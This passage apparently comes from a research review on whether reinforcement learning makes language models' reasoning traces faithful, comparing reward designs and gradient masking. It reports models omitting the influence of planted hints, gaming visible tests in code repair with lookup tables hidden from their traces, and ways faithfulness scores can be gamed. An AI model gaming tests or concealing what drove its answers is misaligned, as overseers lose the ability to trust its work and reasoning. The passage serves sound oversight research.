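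However, the result fits two explanations, because the examples both changed a habit and taught the model a method that worked. Final accuracy was about 0.3 without examples and between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. Once the written steps help the model answer correctly, an outcome reward reinforces traces that contain them. Yu and colleagues saw a similar improvement without any examples on difficult competition mathematics, where plain outcome training raised accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56 and causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51.

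At the other extreme, when Llama 3.2-3B finished training on futoshiki, a logic puzzle, its trace read "reasoning process here", which was the placeholder text from its instructions. The reward did not depend on this text, so training put no pressure on the model to replace it.

None of these tasks contained a planted hint, so the experiment provides evidence about whether a model uses and writes out its steps, but only indirect evidence about whether it names an influence on its answer.

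### Paying for a better trace

If traces are uninformative because the reward is indifferent to them, a reward that depends on them should improve them. Yu and colleagues tested this without any worked examples:

reward = score for the answer + weight × score for the trace

The score for the trace was either sufficiency, judged by GPT-4o-mini, or causal importance, estimated by cutting the trace at every tenth of its length. With a weight of 1, each reward improved the property it targeted and generally improved the other property too. Final accuracy was about the same as under the plain outcome reward, though the model learned more slowly at first in three repeated runs with the causal-importance reward.

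A model could game the sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, which would give the reader everything needed to answer it. Yu and colleagues therefore also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. They don't report a similar check for causal importance. A model could raise that score by delaying any sign of its answer until the last lines, which would make the early cuts look more damaging.

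These runs started from the same habits as the plain runs, so the change in reward must have caused the difference. The Llama experiment instead kept the reward constant and changed the starting habits. Together, the experiments show that the outcome depends on both.

A reward can also depend on whether other models can follow the trace. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut each trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had three listener models finish it. The original model earned a point whenever a listener reached the same answer it had, right or wrong, so a trace could earn up to nine points.

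They then tested the trained models on prompts in which a user suggested an answer. The table shows averages over four reasoning benchmarks for Qwen3-14B. "Hint cited" is the share of changed answers for which the response contained at least one phrase from a list of phrases about the hint. The last two columns measure how much the model needs its trace to answer correctly and how much mistakes inserted into the trace affect its answers. Higher values in these columns mean the model relies more on its trace.

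| Training | Accuracy | Hint cited | Needs its trace | Follows mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Reward for listener agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| Agreement first, then supervised training on answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |
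| Reward for citing the hint | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 |

Rewarding only correct answers slightly reduced citation of the hint, so plain outcome training again brought no gain. Rewarding agreement raised citation by four points, even though hints aren't part of that reward. The listeners also see the prompt, so they could use any hint in it without help from the trace. The increase must therefore be a side effect of writing traces that others can follow.

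With the two rewards combined, accuracy and citation both ended below their starting levels, and the part of the reward for correctness stopped improving during training. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two signals conflict. The weights may have contributed, because a correct answer adds only three points in their formula. A wrong answer that all nine continuations reach therefore earns 9 points, more than the 8 points for a correct answer that five of them reach.

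Training for agreement first and then teaching correct answers separately, with a loss that ignored the words of the trace, worked better. It recovered the lost accuracy and kept more than half of the gain in citation. The conflict therefore came at least partly from putting both aims into one reward, and it doesn't show that an informative trace has to reduce accuracy.

### A faithfulness reward that did nothing

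In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given moment in a group conversation. One version was rewarded only for correct decisions. Another also received a 30% bonus for a correct decision if the full reasoning trace led to a different decision than a shortened one.

The bonus made no measurable difference. On a score that weights speaking and silence equally, the model got 0.536 before training, 0.520 with the plain reward and 0.549 with the bonus. Plain-reward runs with different random seeds differed from each other by more than the two rewards did. The bonus was supposed to encourage the model to rely more on the content of its reasoning, but that reliance didn't reliably increase either.

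One likely reason is that the bonus measured the wrong thing. Replacing the missing half of a trace with neutral filler of the same length changed more decisions than cutting it. Much of the effect of cutting a trace therefore came from disrupting the format of the reasoning, which pushed the model toward the decisions it makes without reasoning. The content still had a modest but reliable influence. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model could earn the bonus by depending more on the presence of reasoning, without depending more on its content.

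The other reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose samples all earn the same reward. Since the bonus applied only to correct decisions, training couldn't fix the cases where the model was confidently wrong. Mendi and Bent increased the usable training signal by an estimated five to ten times, but performance plateaued at the same level.

This failure is only weak evidence against the idea that rewards that don't depend on a trace's content cause uninformative traces, because the new reward depended mainly on the format of the reasoning and much less on its content. It does show that adding a faithfulness term to a reward doesn't guarantee that the reward favors faithful reasoning. The variation between runs is also a reason to be cautious about small effects elsewhere, such as the two-point drop in citation under the correctness reward, but it is too small to cast doubt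 on the difference between 11% and 94%.

### Changing the update but not the reward

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* leaves the reward alone and changes which parts of the model's computation can learn from it. Gradient masking stops the update from strengthening the direct link from prompt to answer, such as reading B straight from the professor's hint:

1. The model writes its traces and answers as usual, and the checker scores them as usual.
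2. To compute the update, the training program runs each response through the model again. The answer can still attend to the prompt, so no probability changes.
3. The program then works backwards to find how each weight affected the probability of the response. Wherever an answer token attends to a prompt token, it treats the strength of that attention as a fixed number.
4. The update can therefore strengthen the links from prompt to trace and from trace to answer, but learns nothing through the link from prompt to answer.

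In the paper's notation, z is the attention score between two tokens before the model converts scores into weights. G is 1 if the link runs from an answer token to a prompt token and 0 otherwise. The score becomes

stop(G × z) + (1 − G) × z

The function "stop" returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The formula gives the original score z for every link and a gradient of zero for the direct links.

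The paper also tests three related changes. One hides the prompt from the answer altogether while computing the weight update. Another, called CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the weight update. The third disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, making the prompt a less reliable source for the answer.

In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model multiplied and divided numbers after reading a hint, a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. A model that always copied the hint would score about 75%, and most of the models levelled off near that score. Under ordinary training, the hint's value seldom appeared in the trace. Gradient masking and the other three changes made it appear much more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong.

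The hinted value's appearance in the trace is a weak sign of acknowledgment, because when the professor's guess is right, a trace that works out the answer without using the hint contains the same number. A second, more convincing test changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace and compared how far each change moved the answer's probabilities. Under ordinary training the prompt became increasingly dominant, while under gradient masking the trace mattered about as much as the prompt or more. Gradient masking had therefore shifted the hint's influence toward the trace, although a trace can contain the number without any mention of its source.

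**Code repair.** Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to fix buggy programs, and the reward depended on tests they could see. They learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected output for each visible test. The smaller model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its traces discussed general problems such as empty input and almost never revealed the lookup table. Gradient masking failed in the same way. With the other three changes, the traces revealed the table much more often, most consistently with CoT Gradient. A language model judging the traces found the same pattern.

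The paper doesn't explain why gradient masking worked for arithmetic and failed here. A likely reason is that the model could already copy test cases from the prompt, so training only had to make it start a lookup table more often. Training could do that without strengthening any link to the prompt. Hiding the prompt during the update prevents this kind of learning, because the model can then predict the test cases only if the trace contains them. CoT Gradient prevents it by keeping the answer's own positions from changing the weights.

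Even a mask that works doesn't force the model to state the hint's influence in words. The model's internal state at an ordinary word in the trace, such as "therefore", can carry information about the hint, and the model can use that information when it produces the answer. This would count as a link through the trace, but a person reading the trace would see only "therefore".

**Mathematics training without hints.** The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on 17,000 ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only when they tested it. Gradient masking needed too much memory for traces of this length, so they compared ordinary training with CoT Gradient. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. Under ordinary training, the share of hint-following traces that acknowledged the hint fell during training. With CoT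 Gradient, explicit acknowledgment stayed stable, and a looser measure of acknowledgment levelled off at around 90%.

This is the most informative of the three comparisons for the plateau, because no hint affected the reward. Ordinary training still lowered acknowledgment, whereas Xiong and colleagues found an early rise with mathematics data. Their models could already write long traces, but the model here was an ordinary chat model, so different starting habits may explain the difference.

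The comparison also helps to show whether a model omits hints out of habit or because it can't name them. Both models started from the same weights and followed the same hints at similar rates, but one kept acknowledging them and the other increasingly didn't. The second model's omissions therefore can't be explained by models of its kind being unable to name these hints. The result doesn't show why CoT Gradient helped, because two explanations would produce the same curve. It may have protected an existing habit of mentioning hints, or it may have made the answer depend more on the trace, as the paper's other measures suggest.

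### When acknowledgment becomes a formula

A model can get a perfect acknowledgment score without being able to tell what influenced its answers. Suppose a hint changes 30 answers out of 100, and the model writes "the hint influenced my answer" in all 100 traces. Its acknowledgment rate is 100%, because the rate covers only the 30 changed answers and leaves out the 70 false statements. A reward for acknowledgment could easily teach a model to claim influence every time.

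Directly rewarding Qwen3-14B for citing hints raised its citation rate by 12.5 points, more than any other training method in the comparison, but accuracy fell by almost five points and the model relied less on its trace. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that such a reward treats one symptom of unfaithfulness. Their phrase search also can't distinguish considered admissions from stock ones.

Disclosures can become formulaic even when training doesn't reward formulaic wording. After the supervised step, the Llama traces usually named both the hinted answer and the one the model would otherwise have given. After outcome training, most had shrunk to statements like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C," which disclose the hint but not what the model would have answered without it.

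Turpin and colleagues checked for false acknowledgments in cases where the hint had not changed the answer. Before outcome training, the prepared model falsely acknowledged the hint's influence in only 3% of these cases. But such cases made up about 90% of the total, so 1,000 responses would include roughly 27 false acknowledgments and 45 true ones.

They also tracked balanced accuracy, the average of the acknowledgment rate and the share of unaffected answers for which the trace correctly doesn't attribute the answer to the hint. Guessing scores 50%. The prepared model started at 68%, peaked at 77% partway through outcome training, then fell to 57% as it began acknowledging the hint almost every time. If its acknowledgment rate was at least 94% by then, it correctly avoided attributing the answer to the hint in at most 20% of unaffected cases.

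The peak shows that the model could distinguish the two kinds of case to some extent, so the early part of the rise was more than recitation. The final 94% is weaker evidence, because by the end the hint decided nearly every answer and a model that always acknowledged it would nearly always be right. That figure rules out an inability to write the acknowledgment, but not an inability to detect when a hint has influenced the model.

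Counterfactual simulation training, a 2026 method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts, builds a check of this kind into the reward. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes the method as rewarding traces that help a second model predict what the first model would do with a different prompt. In the chemistry question, the second model might have to predict what the first would answer without the professor's hint. If the hint had changed the answer from C to B, a trace that gave only chemical reasons for B would lead the second model to predict B instead of C, and the trace would lose reward. If the first model would have answered B anyway, a trace that automatically credited the professor could lead the second model to wrongly predict a different answer.
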